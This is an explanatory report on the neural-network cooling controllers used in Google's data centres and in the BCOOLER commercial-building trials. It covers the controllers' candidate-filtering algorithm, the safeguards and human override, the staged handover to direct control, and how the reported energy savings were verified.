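The misreading greatly inflates the financial benefit. DNV's *DeepMind AI Proves Efficient in Managing Data Center Power*, a reprint of a story from The Verge, applied the 15 per cent to all the electricity Google used in 2014, about 4.4 million MWh, and predicted savings of hundreds of millions of dollars over the years. Fifteen per cent of that electricity is about 660,000 MWh a year, while 1.6 per cent is about 71,000 MWh. At the $25 to $40 per MWh that Bloomberg quoted, the smaller amount would be worth $1.8 million to $2.8 million a year if every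 Google site matched the one in the test.

Data Centre Magazine repeated the error in 2026, when it described a 15 per cent improvement in overall PUE and credited it to networks that Google had deployed across its global fleet from 2016. Evans and Gao had reported a test at one site and a plan to roll the system out more broadly.

### The promised publication

Evans and Gao ended their post by promising to "share how we did it in an upcoming publication" so that other operators could benefit. Divakar pointed out that the post did not explain how Google monitored and controlled the cooling equipment, or even what type of cooling the site used, and he expected more details soon.

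No paper reporting the 2016 test has come to light. The closest source is the patent application, which became public in July 2018, two years after the announcement. It describes the method in some detail, including the kinds of input, the screening by predicted temperature and pressure, and the training of the ensembles. It reports no field results, so it cannot fill the gaps in the published account of the test. *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), the granted US patent, adds no measurements. Its main claim is narrower than the application's and covers only systems that use constraint models to screen out settings before ranking the rest by efficiency.

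Google's other papers on cooling do not supply the missing details. Gao wrote his two years before the promise, and Lazic and colleagues' 2018 paper covers their separate server-floor system. In 2022, Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, cited Gamble and Gao's blog post for the earlier work on Google's data centres, which makes it less likely that a fuller account exists.

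## How the controller chooses an action

The direct-control system that Google announced in August 2018 chooses cooling settings every five minutes. As Gamble and Gao described it, the software takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors and feeds it into neural networks, which predict future energy use and temperature for different combinations of settings. It drops low-confidence combinations. It then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet its safety constraints and sends it to the local control system for checking.

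This is close to the 2016 sequence, except that no operator carries out the chosen action. Gamble and Gao did not say how many networks there were, how far ahead they predicted, or how low the confidence had to be for the software to drop an action. They put the number of potential actions in the billions. A number that large could come from the method in the patent by Evans and colleagues, which turns every continuous setting into a list of values and generates every possible combination. In their example, a valve position between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 values. Seven settings with 21 values each would make about 1.8 billion combinations.

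### The algorithm from the commercial trials

Four years later, Luo and colleagues published a full algorithm for BCOOLER, the controller they tested in commercial buildings. They described its core as similar to the algorithm that controls cooling in Google's data centres, but said BCOOLER has many more possible actions and more constraints because it controls several chillers and decides how many pumps run. They also said demand for cooling varies more in a commercial building because it depends on the number of people inside.

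To cope with this, the team hand-picked the networks' inputs, wrote extra rules and sped up the search for settings. The data centre version may have none of these changes. Luo and colleagues gave numerical details only for the commercial buildings.

At one of the two sites, BCOOLER controlled 12 settings. Seven were the water temperature for each of three chillers, the temperature of the water from the cooling towers, the flow of condenser water, the pressure of the chilled water, and a water temperature for free cooling. The other five were the numbers of chillers, free-cooling chillers, cooling towers and two kinds of pump to run.

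### Limits on settings and limits on readings

At each five-minute step t, the software looks for the settings a that minimise expected energy use over a short period ahead, subject to two kinds of constraint:

x ≤ a(t) ≤ y

c(s(t), …, s(t+h)) ≤ u

The first line is the action constraint, where x and y are the lower and upper bounds, such as 40 and 52°F for a chiller's water temperature. The second line is the observation constraint, where s represents the sensor readings over the next h minutes, c is usually the highest reading, and u is the limit, such as a water temperature of 45°F (7.2°C).

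BCOOLER had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Writing them down was hard because facility managers can easily judge whether a particular situation is acceptable, but had never had to list every limit beforehand. One temperature limit was a formula of six other quantities, some read from sensors and some chosen by the manager.

Some constraints conflicted and left the software with no permitted action. Luo and colleagues found that others were too tight when they saw the old rule-based control taking actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take. They and Trane then relaxed those constraints, so any count of violations depends partly on which version of the constraints was in force.

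The team would accept a small amount of violation of the observation constraints. The usual way to allow this is to add a penalty to the energy score, so that the software weighs each violation against the energy it saves, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values. They instead chose a filter that discards any action the networks predict will break a limit.

### What the networks predict

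Each network takes in 50 sensor readings and the 12 proposed settings. It produces 25 predictions, one for the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and one for each of the 24 constrained readings. The network learns to predict the highest value in those 15 minutes for readings with an upper limit, and the lowest value for readings with a lower limit.

The training examples come from the plant's records. Each pairs the readings and settings at one moment with the meter and sensor readings that followed. A month of operation adds about 10,000 examples to the data used for daily retraining.

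BCOOLER uses an ensemble of ten networks with the same structure. Each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order, so the networks differ slightly after training. They should give similar predictions when the data contain many similar situations, but with few such examples each network extrapolates differently and the predictions spread out. The software uses the mean of the ten predictions, μ, as its prediction and their standard deviation, σ, as its measure of uncertainty.

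### From 100,000 candidates to one action

Luo and colleagues allowed the software one minute to go through the following steps:

1. **Generate candidates.** The software combines possible values for each setting, most of them close to the current value and a few further away. It drops combinations that break an action constraint as it builds them. Even a coarse grid with four values per continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations without these constraints. With them, about 100,000 remain, and the software randomly thins any larger set to that number.
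2. **Predict.** All ten networks evaluate every candidate, which gives a μ and a σ for its power and for each constrained reading.
3. **Filter.** The software keeps a candidate only if μ + σ is within the limit for every constrained reading. For a lower limit, the equivalent test is that μ − σ stays above it.
4. **Choose.** In 95 per cent of cases the software exploits what it has learned, which means it picks the candidate with the lowest μ + σ for power. This favours settings that look efficient and that the networks agree on.
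5. **Explore.** In the other 5 per cent, it picks at random from the candidates that passed the filter, giving better odds to those with a low μ − σ for power. Here uncertainty counts in a candidate's favour, because it might turn out better than expected.

The controller makes 288 decisions a day, of which about 14 are exploratory. These reduce efficiency somewhat but produce the varied data that records of rule-based control lack.

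Luo and colleagues wrote separate rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, for one of the largest decisions, how many chillers to run. To limit wear, the plant could not switch a chiller on and off more than once every two hours, so anyone turning one off had to be sure that the rest could cope for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used them only for the other settings. The trials therefore tested the new rules as well as the networks.

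### A worked example

Suppose the water temperature must stay at or below 45°F and three candidates have met all the action constraints. The numbers are invented.

| | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Peak plus one σ (°F) | Score when exploiting: μ + σ (kW) | Score when exploring: μ − σ (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 5 | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 45.2 | rejected | rejected |
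| B | 320 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 44.3 | 325 | 315 |
| C | 315 ± 25 | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 340 | 290 |

Candidate A would use the least power, and its predicted temperature of 44.6°F is below the limit. But the networks' predictions differ by 0.6°F, and adding this gives 45.2°F, which is above the limit, so the filter rejects the candidate.

When exploiting, the software picks B. C has a slightly lower predicted power, but the ten networks' predictions for C vary so much that its score is 15 kW worse than B's. When exploring, the same variation puts C ahead by 25 kW.

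A parameter called β, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how strongly exploration favours C. In their formula, a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to e^(β × score), where a lower power gives a higher score. If the scores are in kilowatts, C is e^0.25, or about 1.28, times as likely to be chosen as B, so the software picks C about 56 per cent of the time and B about 44 per cent.

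That is a mild preference, and in practice there may be tens of thousands of candidates instead of two. Exploration would then be close to a random draw from everything that passed the filter. There is some doubt about this because the paper does not give the units of the score and calls β a temperature, which usually means a number the score is divided by. Dividing by 0.01 would make the software choose C virtually every time.

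### How the filter can fail

The filter keeps the plant within its limits only if the predictions and their uncertainty estimates are both right. Even then, a margin of one standard deviation is fairly thin. If the errors are normally distributed and σ is their true standard deviation, a candidate that only just passes has a 16 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. In the example, the chance is about 5 per cent for C, almost zero for B and about 25 per cent for A, which the filter rejected.

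Now suppose the networks underestimate the uncertainty for A as 0.3°F instead of 0.6°F. A's temperature with the margin is then 44.9°F, so it passes, and the software picks it because it has the best power score. An error in the uncertainty alone has replaced a very safe choice with one that has a one in four chance of breaking the limit.

Such errors are more likely to matter when the software searches through so many candidates. If 50,000 of the 100,000 candidates would break the limit and the filter catches 99.9 per cent of them, 50 still get through. Warmer water usually means less work for the chillers, so those 50 are probably among the remaining candidates with the lowest energy use, which are the ones the software is searching for.

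The spread of an ensemble measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how wrong they are. BCOOLER's ten networks have the same structure and learn from the same data, so they can all make the same error while the spread stays small. In one such error, the early models' predictions often did not change with the proposed settings. A network like that predicts the same temperature for every candidate, so the filter either passes them all or rejects them all.

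Faulty sensors can cause a similar problem. At one point a sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, which the 45°F limit applied to. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues counted this as an improvement that BCOOLER had discovered, and they were right if the main sensor was accurate. If it was reading low, the water was warmer than the limit allowed, and the filter had no reading that would have shown this.

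Recalibration carries the opposite risk. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47°F would produce water at 47°F, but the networks would keep making predictions from the old relationship until they had learned the new one. All ten networks would have learned from the old readings, so there is little reason to expect them to disagree.

The filter also covers only the next 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues considered this long enough for the settings they left to the networks, such as water flow, which responds within about five minutes. But the plant's water and the building can take longer to warm up, so a setting that keeps every reading within its limits for 15 minutes can still lead to a violation later. The software can change the settings every five minutes, which helps as long as a safe change can still prevent the violation.

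### Making the networks respond to the settings

Once they knew that the model was ignoring its settings, Luo and colleagues built tests for this fault. In each test, they took a real situation, changed one setting, and compared the predicted effect with the effect that engineers expected. For instance, they took a moment when the chillers were set to 42°F, raised or lowered the setting by half a degree, and checked the predicted change in energy use. They worked out a few dozen of these expected effects from engineering knowledge and past data.

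They combined the results into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The score is a better check than ordinary prediction error, which had not revealed the fault.

Two changes improved the models. The first was to give them fewer inputs. The team kept 50 of the plant's 176 available measurements, choosing inputs separately for different groups of predictions. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted that because the models' predictions responded more realistically to the settings.

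The second change was to train the models only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, even though there was about ten times as much data from the old rules. Before this, the models still had not learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team suspected that the old rules had tied the settings too closely to the conditions for the models to learn the settings' effect.

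These tests check the average prediction much better than they check σ. Luo and colleagues did not report how often the actual readings fell within one standard deviation of the predictions, which would be the most direct test of whether the filter's margin was the right size. They did compare how often BCOOLER and the old rules broke the limits, which tests the whole system under trial conditions.

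### Which details apply to the data centres

Many of BCOOLER's details appear only in the 2022 paper, but some others also appear as options in the data centre patent by Evans and colleagues.

| | Google's data centres, from Gamble and Gao | Data centre patent, from Evans and colleagues | Commercial buildings, from Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between decisions | 5 minutes | An hour, as an example | 5 minutes |
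| Candidates | "Billions" of potential actions | Every combination on a grid | About 100,000 |
| Networks per ensemble | Not given | 10, as an example | 10 |
| How far ahead they predict | Not given | Usually 30 minutes or more | 15 minutes |
| Use of uncertainty | Drops low-confidence actions | Penalty or bonus in the efficiency score | Penalty or bonus in the energy score, plus a margin of one σ on each limit |
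| Exploration | Not mentioned | Described as an option | 5% of decisions |
| Retraining | Improves with more data; frequency not given | After enough new results, or when performance drops | Daily |

The method of scoring candidates with an ensemble and adjusting for disagreement among its models therefore has a documented origin in Google's data centre work. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), a later patent application on direct control, strengthens the connection by giving the earlier patent's method as an example of a system that could supply the settings. But the 100,000 candidates, the one-σ margin on the limits, the 5 per cent exploration rate, the daily retraining and the 15-minute horizon are known only for the commercial buildings.

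The planning horizon may well have been different. Evans and colleagues expected long-term planning to become more important as recommendations became more frequent. BCOOLER makes decisions much more often than the system in their hourly example, but it has a shorter horizon.

The amount of data probably differed too. A graph by Gamble and Gao shows more than 80 million training examples by July 2018, compared with BCOOLER's 10,000 a month. These can't be counts of the same thing, because one example every five minutes comes to only about 105,000 per site per year. Still, prediction should have been easier for a data centre system with several sites and a steady load than for a new controller in a shopping centre.

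### Whether it is reinforcement learning

BCOOLER has features of both reinforcement learning and predictive control. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward that depends on the results, and learns to choose actions that earn more reward over time. Predictive control uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions over a limited period, applies the best action, and repeats the calculation at the next step.

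Luo and colleagues call this approach reinforcement learning. Its reward is the negative of the energy used, and it explores and learns from the results of its own actions. They describe the daily cycle as a form of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between estimating how good different actions are and choosing better ones.

The networks learn by ordinary regression on recorded outcomes. The software then searches within explicit limits for the best action over the next 15 minutes, much as a predictive controller would. Unlike typical predictive control, which plans a whole sequence of future settings, BCOOLER chooses only the next settings. Its networks learn the average power that followed such a choice in the past, whatever the later settings were.

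Researchers do not distinguish consistently between model-predictive control and reinforcement learning. Lazic and colleagues use "model-predictive control" in the title of their paper on Google's server-floor controller, but call the controller a reinforcement learning agent in the abstract. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) classifies that controller as predictive control, separately from reinforcement learning, and refers to Google's 2016 system only as "neural network recommendations".

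The data centre controller is harder to classify because Google has published less about it. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) accepts BCOOLER as a case of reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data centres as confirmed "unless a public primary source establishes an RL controller rather than predictive control". The survey is not entirely consistent on this, since the same discussion describes BCOOLER as building on earlier reinforcement learning for data centre cooling.

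Gamble and Gao did not use the term in their announcement, but the trade publication Electronics Cooling did, in *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Googles data center cooling* (2018). According to TWIML AI's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage*, Hassabis had suggested in presentations that the 2016 system used a technique like Deep Q Networks, the reinforcement learning method DeepMind used to train programs to play Atari games.

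The patents are more direct sources, but they don't settle whether the controller uses reinforcement learning. Evans and colleagues wrote that their models use supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) and also "contain a reinforcement learning loop". Gao and colleagues wrote that the network in a direct-control system "may be trained using reinforcement learning", which allows for other methods.

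The best evidence is still the statement by Luo and colleagues that their core reinforcement learning algorithm was similar to the one in the data centres. Their first author, Jerry Luo, is also named as an inventor on the direct-control application, alongside Gamble and Gao. The team was in a position to know, so reinforcement learning is probably a fair description. But Rawat is right that nobody outside the company can check that description against a published account of the data centre algorithm.

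Gamble and Gao wrote that the software eliminated actions with low confidence, which suggests that it was cautious about trying uncertain settings on plants that were cooling live servers, if it deliberately tried them at all. Avoiding such exploration would have reduced the immediate risk, but the networks would then have learned mostly from settings they already rated highly, with less evidence to correct wrong predictions about the others.

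## Safeguards, human override and the handover to direct control

Several neural networks can all recommend the same bad setting, so a plant that cools live servers needs protection that works even when the networks are wrong. Gamble and Gao listed eight safeguards in their 2018 announcement. They explained four in a few sentences each and gave the others a single line. The last column of the table lists details that the announcement leaves out.

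| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | While the software is choosing | Drops actions in which the software has low confidence | The threshold; what happens if no action passes |
| Two-layer verification | Before a setting reaches the equipment | Checks the setting in the cloud, then again at the site | What the site does with a setting that fails |
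| Constant communication | All the time | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the plant | How long the site waits after losing contact |
| Continuous monitoring | All the time | Looks for violations of the safety constraints | How large or long a violation must be |
| Automatic failover | After a violation | Puts the plant into a "neutral state" | What the neutral state is |
| Smooth transfer | During a failover | Prevents sudden changes to the plant | How long the transfer takes |
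| Rules as backup | When the plant leaves AI control | Run the plant as they did before | How often engineers test them |
| Human override | Whenever an operator chooses | Takes precedence over any AI action | Who may restart AI control |

### Checks before a setting reaches the plant

Uncertainty estimation mainly protects against unfamiliar conditions, such as a combination of weather and machines that rarely appears in the training data. It fails when the networks make the same error. Gamble and Gao described it as the software's confidence that something is "a good action", which could refer to energy, safety or both. The prediction that a setting saves energy might be much more certain than the prediction that it keeps the servers cool, so a single confidence score could hide the more important doubt about cooling. BCOOLER, the controller for commercial buildings, kept separate uncertainty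 estimates for energy and for each limit.

Every setting the software chooses goes through two checks. In the cloud, the software compares the setting with limits that the data centre's operators wrote. The on-site control system then compares it with its own limits. This second check can catch an out-of-range setting caused by a programming error or a network fault, and it would still work if an intruder took over the cloud software. It can't catch a bad setting that is within the limits.

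A site could respond to a failed check by ignoring the setting, replacing it with a permitted value, or ending AI control. Luo and colleagues noted that in the commercial trials, the building's own system could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. This protects the plant but can corrupt the training data. If the software sends 47°F, the site applies 45°F, and the log records 47°F, the next model is trained on the results of 45°F as if they came from 47°F.

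A second check also adds less protection if someone copied the operators' list of limits from the cloud to the site, because both checks then contain any mistake in that list.

### Monitoring, failover and the neutral state

Because the software runs in the cloud, a broken network link would leave the local control loops following the last settings they received. This would do little harm in steady weather but could matter if the load jumps or a pump fails. Constant communication lets the site detect the break, and the site then needs a limit on how long it keeps the old settings. With an update due every five minutes, a site that allows two missed updates would run on old settings for at least ten minutes.

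The software can also receive old data over a working link. When a reading was missing from the current five-minute window, Luo and colleagues' software could use an earlier one from within a set period, as long as the gap was small. This avoids interrupting AI control for every lost reading, but the software may choose settings based on a temperature that has since changed.

Monitoring and failover together cover cases where the networks predicted that a setting was safe but the sensor readings show otherwise. They act only after the plant has crossed a limit, so the limits must leave room for the temperature to keep rising while the failover takes effect. If a single reading slightly over a limit counts as a violation, sensor noise will keep taking the plant out of AI control, but if the reading has to stay well over the limit for half an hour, the response to a real fault will come late.

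The most serious gap in the announcement is that it does not define the neutral state. The term might mean the engineers' rules, the last settings that worked, or a fixed set of cautious settings with extra machines running. Gamble and Gao listed the rules as a separate safeguard, so the neutral state may come before them. No single state suits every fault. Holding the last settings is reasonable after a lost link, but after a violation it may keep the harmful setting in place. Running more pumps helps if a hall is too hot, but makes high water pressure worse.

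Smooth transfer protects the equipment from abrupt changes when control passes from the software to the rules. Suppose the rules set the tower water 6°C colder than the software did. Making that change immediately could send every fan to full speed and start several machines at once. Lowering the temperature by 1°C every five minutes would avoid this but take half an hour. That is too slow for an emergency, so the system would need to be able to skip the ramp.

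Once the transfer is complete, the rules can run the plant without the cloud or the networks. Years of use have tested them, but they must start from whatever state the software left the plant in. BCOOLER could not switch a chiller on and off more than once in two hours. If it turned a chiller off and failed ten minutes later, and the same restriction applied to the rules, that chiller would have to stay off for most of the two hours.

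The rules also need upkeep. The commercial buildings' rules were in good order because engineers had tuned them for the trials, and the rules then ran the plant every other day. At a site where the software runs the plant for months, an error in the rules could go unnoticed until a failover.

### Safeguards that can fail together

Two checks that fail independently let through far fewer bad settings than one check does. If each misses one bad setting in 20, only one in 400 gets past both. But if the same fault causes every miss, one in 20 still gets past both.

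A faulty sensor is the clearest example of a shared cause of failure. If the sensor on the main water supply reads 2°F low, the cloud check passes settings that make the water too warm, because the networks were trained on that sensor's readings. The local check passes them too if it depends on the same sensor. Monitoring then finds no violation, so the failover never starts. Even if it did, the backup rules would control the water temperature using the same false reading, and the operator's screen would also show that reading.

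A fixed cap on the chiller's setpoint would still work, because it needs no reading from the main sensor. But in the trials, a cap of 45°F would have blocked BCOOLER's 47°F chiller setting, removing both its risk and its saving.

Such faults are not rare. At their first site, Luo and colleagues found sensors that jumped suddenly, stuck at one value or gave physically implausible readings. Software can easily screen out an implausible reading. A sensor stuck at 44°F is harder to detect because 44°F is a normal value, and its reading stays below a 45°F limit however warm the water gets.

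The team also found sensors whose units differed from those in the constraint definitions. If the upper limit is 45°F but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20°C (68°F) passes the check despite being over the limit. Google had made a similar mistake with its gas meters in 2011.

Automatic checks caught many of these faults while BCOOLER was running. The team discovered others only by watching its performance closely, or when the building's system took control back from it. This failover therefore also helped detect faults, although a person had to find the cause.

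Safeguards that run in the same place can also fail together. The uncertainty estimate and the first verification run in the cloud, while the second verification and the backup rules run at the site. The announcement doesn't specify where the monitoring and failover run. If they run in the cloud, losing the site's connection to it would disable them just when the plant needs them.

Changes to the local equipment and software can invalidate earlier tests. During the commercial trials, engineers several times changed the program that read BCOOLER's actions and sent commands to the equipment, so a test of the local layer in the first week would not have covered the version running in the final week.

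Redundant cooling systems can also fail together, as several did at one of Google's London data centres during the 2022 heatwave, according to TechRadar's *Google says it shut down a key data center to save it*. Engineers powered down the data centre during repairs, and the disruption to cloud services lasted more than 18 hours. Google blamed the equipment failures and the extreme heat. The eight safeguards would probably have helped little, because they protect the plant from bad control but don't reduce the heat coming from the servers.

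### From an analyst's tool to direct control

Google removed people from routine decisions in stages. In May 2014, Data Center Knowledge reported that the neural network, then still a tool for analysts, would not take over managing any Google data centre. Direct control began around September 2017, judging by a graph in the 2018 announcement.

| | 2014 model | 2016 recommendations | 2018 direct control |
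|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a setting | Engineers, using the model's estimates | Software | Software |
| Who approves it | Engineers | Operators | Software and the local control system, within limits that operators set |
| Who applies it | Staff | Operators | Local control system |
| How often | Occasionally | Every hour, in the patent's example | Every five minutes |

According to Gamble and Gao, the operators suggested the move to direct control because they were tired of carrying out recommendations by hand and wanted to know if they could get similar savings without that work. This is a good reason to automate, but it doesn't show whether the software was safe without the operators' vetting, which had itself been a safeguard.

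The system produced new settings every five minutes, so it would have been impractical for operators to go back to approving each one. They had to supervise it by setting its limits and watching the results. The announcement accordingly describes them as having full control of the "operating boundaries".

Google partly made up for the loss of vetting by giving the software less freedom. Gamble and Gao wrote that they had confined it to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, accepting smaller energy savings. They gave no figures for the range, but from the context it was probably narrower than the one the recommendation system had used. A smaller range limits how much harm a wrong setting can do and keeps the networks closer to the conditions in their training data.

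Even within this range, the software did things the operators had not been doing. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said it used winter weather to make "colder than normal water". The limits were evidently wide enough to allow new behaviour, which the software needed in order to save energy.

Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range "as the technology matures", but did not say how they would judge its maturity. Each expansion would make the earlier operating record less relevant. A year of safe operation with tower water between 18 and 22°C, for example, is weak evidence about operation at 15°C, where the networks have less data and the equipment may respond differently. A cautious operator would therefore treat each wider range as a new trial.

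### How control changed hands in the commercial trials

Luo and colleagues published a more detailed switching procedure, for the commercial buildings:

1. The rules run the plant by default.
2. When BCOOLER is ready, it starts sending settings, but the building's system does not apply them.
3. An operator of the building's system flips a switch to accept the settings.
4. The plant returns to the rules automatically if BCOOLER violates a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. It also does so if BCOOLER produces no action, whether because of a bug or because the constraints conflict.
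5. The BCOOLER team or Trane can also turn AI control off by hand if its recommendations make them uncomfortable.
6. Trane must flip the switch again before AI control can resume.

The last requirement probably applied to automatic shutdowns too, since the rules were the default and the procedure includes no automatic restart. But the paper gives it straight after the manual shutdown, so it may have applied only to manual ones.

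Under this procedure, either partner or the automatic checks can stop the software, but only the building's side can start it. Requiring a person to restart it also prevents the plant from switching back and forth between BCOOLER and the rules. With automatic restarts, the switching could continue indefinitely if a fault disappeared whenever the rules took over and returned whenever BCOOLER did.

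The fallback here is clearly defined, unlike the neutral state in the data centres, but the "tolerable amount" has no published value. An exit did not necessarily mean that the plant was in danger, because two contradictory constraints could cause one on an ordinary day.

An operator who switched on AI control approved the system as a whole, but daily retraining kept changing the model. The published procedure did not require the building's operator to approve each new version. An operator who turned on AI control in July might have been supervising a noticeably different model by September.

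In the trials, BCOOLER and the rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site, which allowed for up to about 90 normal changeovers per site. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each changeover from their energy results because the effects of one controller could carry over to the next. Carry-over also affects a human override, since the plant may keep responding to the software's last settings for a while after an operator switches the software off. The trial changeovers were planned, whereas a failover starts when something has gone wrong.

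Google's data centres may use a similar procedure, but the 2018 announcement covers only how operators leave AI control, not whether AI control stays off after an automatic failover until a person intervenes.

### Testing a controller before it runs a plant

A later research group set out a more gradual route to direct control. Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, presented a simulator based on the liquid cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They proposed four phases:

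1. Train the controller in the simulator, and develop guardrails that stop it from breaking temperature or power limits.
2. Test it on a small physical cooling system built for the purpose.
3. Run it in "shadow mode" at a real data centre, where it reads live data and logs its decisions without acting on them. Operators compare these decisions with those of the existing controller.
4. Let it control a limited, non-critical part of the plant under supervision, then expand its role.

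This is a plan, and the results in their paper come from simulation. The comparison is still useful because each phase exposes the controller to a new kind of problem while limiting the damage from a mistake.

Google's recommendation stage was closest to shadow mode, because operators rather than the software controlled the plant. It produced better evidence of energy savings than shadow mode would have, since operators carried out the advice and Google could measure the effect. If a controller in shadow mode would have set the water to 47°F while the plant ran at 44°F, the log cannot show what would have happened at 47°F. Shadow mode also does not reveal errors that build up over time, because the existing controller determines the conditions at the next step.

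Shadow mode is better at revealing dangerous decisions because it records what the software would have done in a storm or after a pump failure, without the risk of trying it. An operator's rejection of a bad recommendation gives the same information, but only if someone records it.

The narrower operating range served much the same purpose as the fourth phase, although it limited the settings the software could choose rather than the part of the plant it controlled. Gamble and Gao did not report using a simulator to test faults, a separate physical test system, or a period of logging before the software took control, and they did not say whether one site went first. Google may have done any of these things without announcing them.

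Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plant for the commercial trials, so they could not have carried out the first phase. Their switch allowed a form of shadow mode, however, because BCOOLER sent settings before anyone accepted them. They did not report how long BCOOLER ran this way.

Time was also short, because the facility manager expected BCOOLER to perform as well as the rules within a few weeks. Its most useful training data came from its own operation, so a long period in shadow mode would have delayed its learning.

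A physical test system would be most useful for testing failures. Engineers could stop a pump, freeze a sensor reading or cut the network link without endangering live servers, and time the failover. These events might not occur during months of normal operation.

### What "always in control" means

Gamble and Gao wrote that the operators were "always in control" and could leave AI control at any time. This authority protects the servers only if an operator notices the problem, realises that the software is causing it, and switches to the rule-based controls early enough for them to correct it.

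The time available depends on what has failed. Suppose the hall at the hypothetical site, whose servers draw 3,500 kW, contains 10,000 cubic metres of air. If all cooling stopped and only the air absorbed the heat, the temperature would rise by 10°C in about 35 seconds. The metal in the servers and racks also absorbs heat. If 350 tonnes of it warmed as fast as the air, the same rise would take about nine minutes. Metal warms more slowly than air, so the real time would be between these two figures.

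When only the chillers fail and the pumps keep running, cold water can extend the time available to respond. Warming 500 tonnes of water by 2°C could absorb about 20 minutes of the site's heat.

A total loss of cooling therefore leaves an operator very little time, and changing controllers would not restart a pump that had lost power. Human override is better suited to slow problems, such as water that gets warmer over an afternoon or a fan that keeps speeding up and slowing down. The operator then has time to check other readings and call a colleague.

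Operators can struggle to tell a good setting from a bad one, even when they have time to check. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) described an incident at one of Google's data centres in the American Midwest shortly before the company's 2018 announcement. During a tornado watch, the AI system changed the cooling plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive. On closer scrutiny, the change proved to be the right way to save energy in those conditions.

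This was a success for the software, but it also shows why overriding it is difficult. Rejecting the strange settings would have wasted energy, and operators who have seen such settings work will be slower to reject the next ones. Saving energy may also be the wrong priority during a tornado watch, when the site could lose power at any moment and an operator might reasonably prefer to run extra cooling capacity. The software will not account for that preference unless someone has written it into the constraints.

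Explanations from a controller could help operators judge unusual settings. Naug and colleagues trained language models to control a simulated cooling system and explain their actions, then asked people who knew the field to assess the explanations. In one case, the assessor agreed with the reason for a warmer coolant setting but found no explanation of how the controller had divided the coolant among three branches. A partial explanation like this could make an operator too confident in the unexplained part of the action.

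Research on how people work with machines gives further reason for caution. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant leaves its operators to watch for rare faults, a task that people do poorly. She cited evidence that even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also lose skill through lack of practice, yet they have to take over when the plant behaves abnormally, which is when they need the most skill.

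Google's design avoids part of this problem. Automatic monitoring covers the known limits, and an operator who leaves AI control switches the plant to rule-based control instead of running it by hand. But operators still have to catch problems the constraints don't cover, and there may be no alarm for those.

A site could run on the rules for one planned day a month, to check that they still work and give the staff regular practice at the switch. It would lose about 3 per cent of its energy savings. Peter Pellerzi, a Google engineer, stresses the value of real-world testing in Google's podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, which also covers AI for cooling plants.

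## The 2018 savings record and Google's later efficiency figures

Google's public evidence that direct control saved energy consists of one graph and a few sentences in the August 2018 announcement. Gamble and Gao reported that the system used 12 per cent less power per ton of cooling than a historical baseline at launch, and around 30 per cent less nine months later. They described the 30 per cent as an average and said the system was running in "multiple" data centres. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) published the same account on Google's blog as *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, without adding any figures.

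kW/ton is a suitable measure because, at a steady load, it changes only with cooling energy. But the result depends on which machines the meters cover, and Gamble and Gao did not list them. For example, colder water can let the fans in the server hall slow down. If the meters covered only the chillers, pumps and towers, the figure would exclude that saving, and it would also exclude the extra fan power if the software saved energy by making the water warmer.

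### What a before-and-after comparison needs

A meter cannot record the energy that a plant would have used under its old controller, so someone has to estimate it. The usual method appears in the Efficiency Valuation Organization's *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018), a guide to measurement and verification (M&V) from the body also known as EVO:

savings = baseline energy − energy after the change ± adjustments

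Routine adjustments account for conditions that vary constantly, mainly the weather and the plant's workload. An analyst typically fits a model to data from the baseline period, such as one that predicts energy use from wet-bulb temperature and cooling load. The analyst then enters the later period's weather and load to estimate how much energy the plant would have used under the old controller. Non-routine adjustments account for changes in things that normally stay the same, such as the installed equipment. Draft guidelines from the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) make the same distinction.

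These adjustments can change a result a great deal. Suppose a plant averaged 0.20 kW/ton in its baseline year and 0.14 under a new controller, an apparent saving of 30 per cent. If the second year was cooler and the old rules would have used 0.18, the saving is 22 per cent. If staff also cleaned the heat exchangers, and the old rules would then have used 0.17, it is 18 per cent. If the second year was instead hotter and the old rules would have used 0.22, the saving is 36 per cent.

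The Efficiency Valuation Organization recommends a baseline that covers a full operating cycle, from highest to lowest energy use, and comes immediately before the decision to make the change. The period after the change should also cover at least one full cycle. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL, 2019) lists what a savings report based on meter readings should contain, including a description of the model and a plot of the baseline data.

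| Verification guidance | The 2018 announcement |
|---|---|
| A stated boundary around the metered equipment | Not given |
| A baseline covering a full cycle just before the change | A "historical baseline before AI control", without dates |
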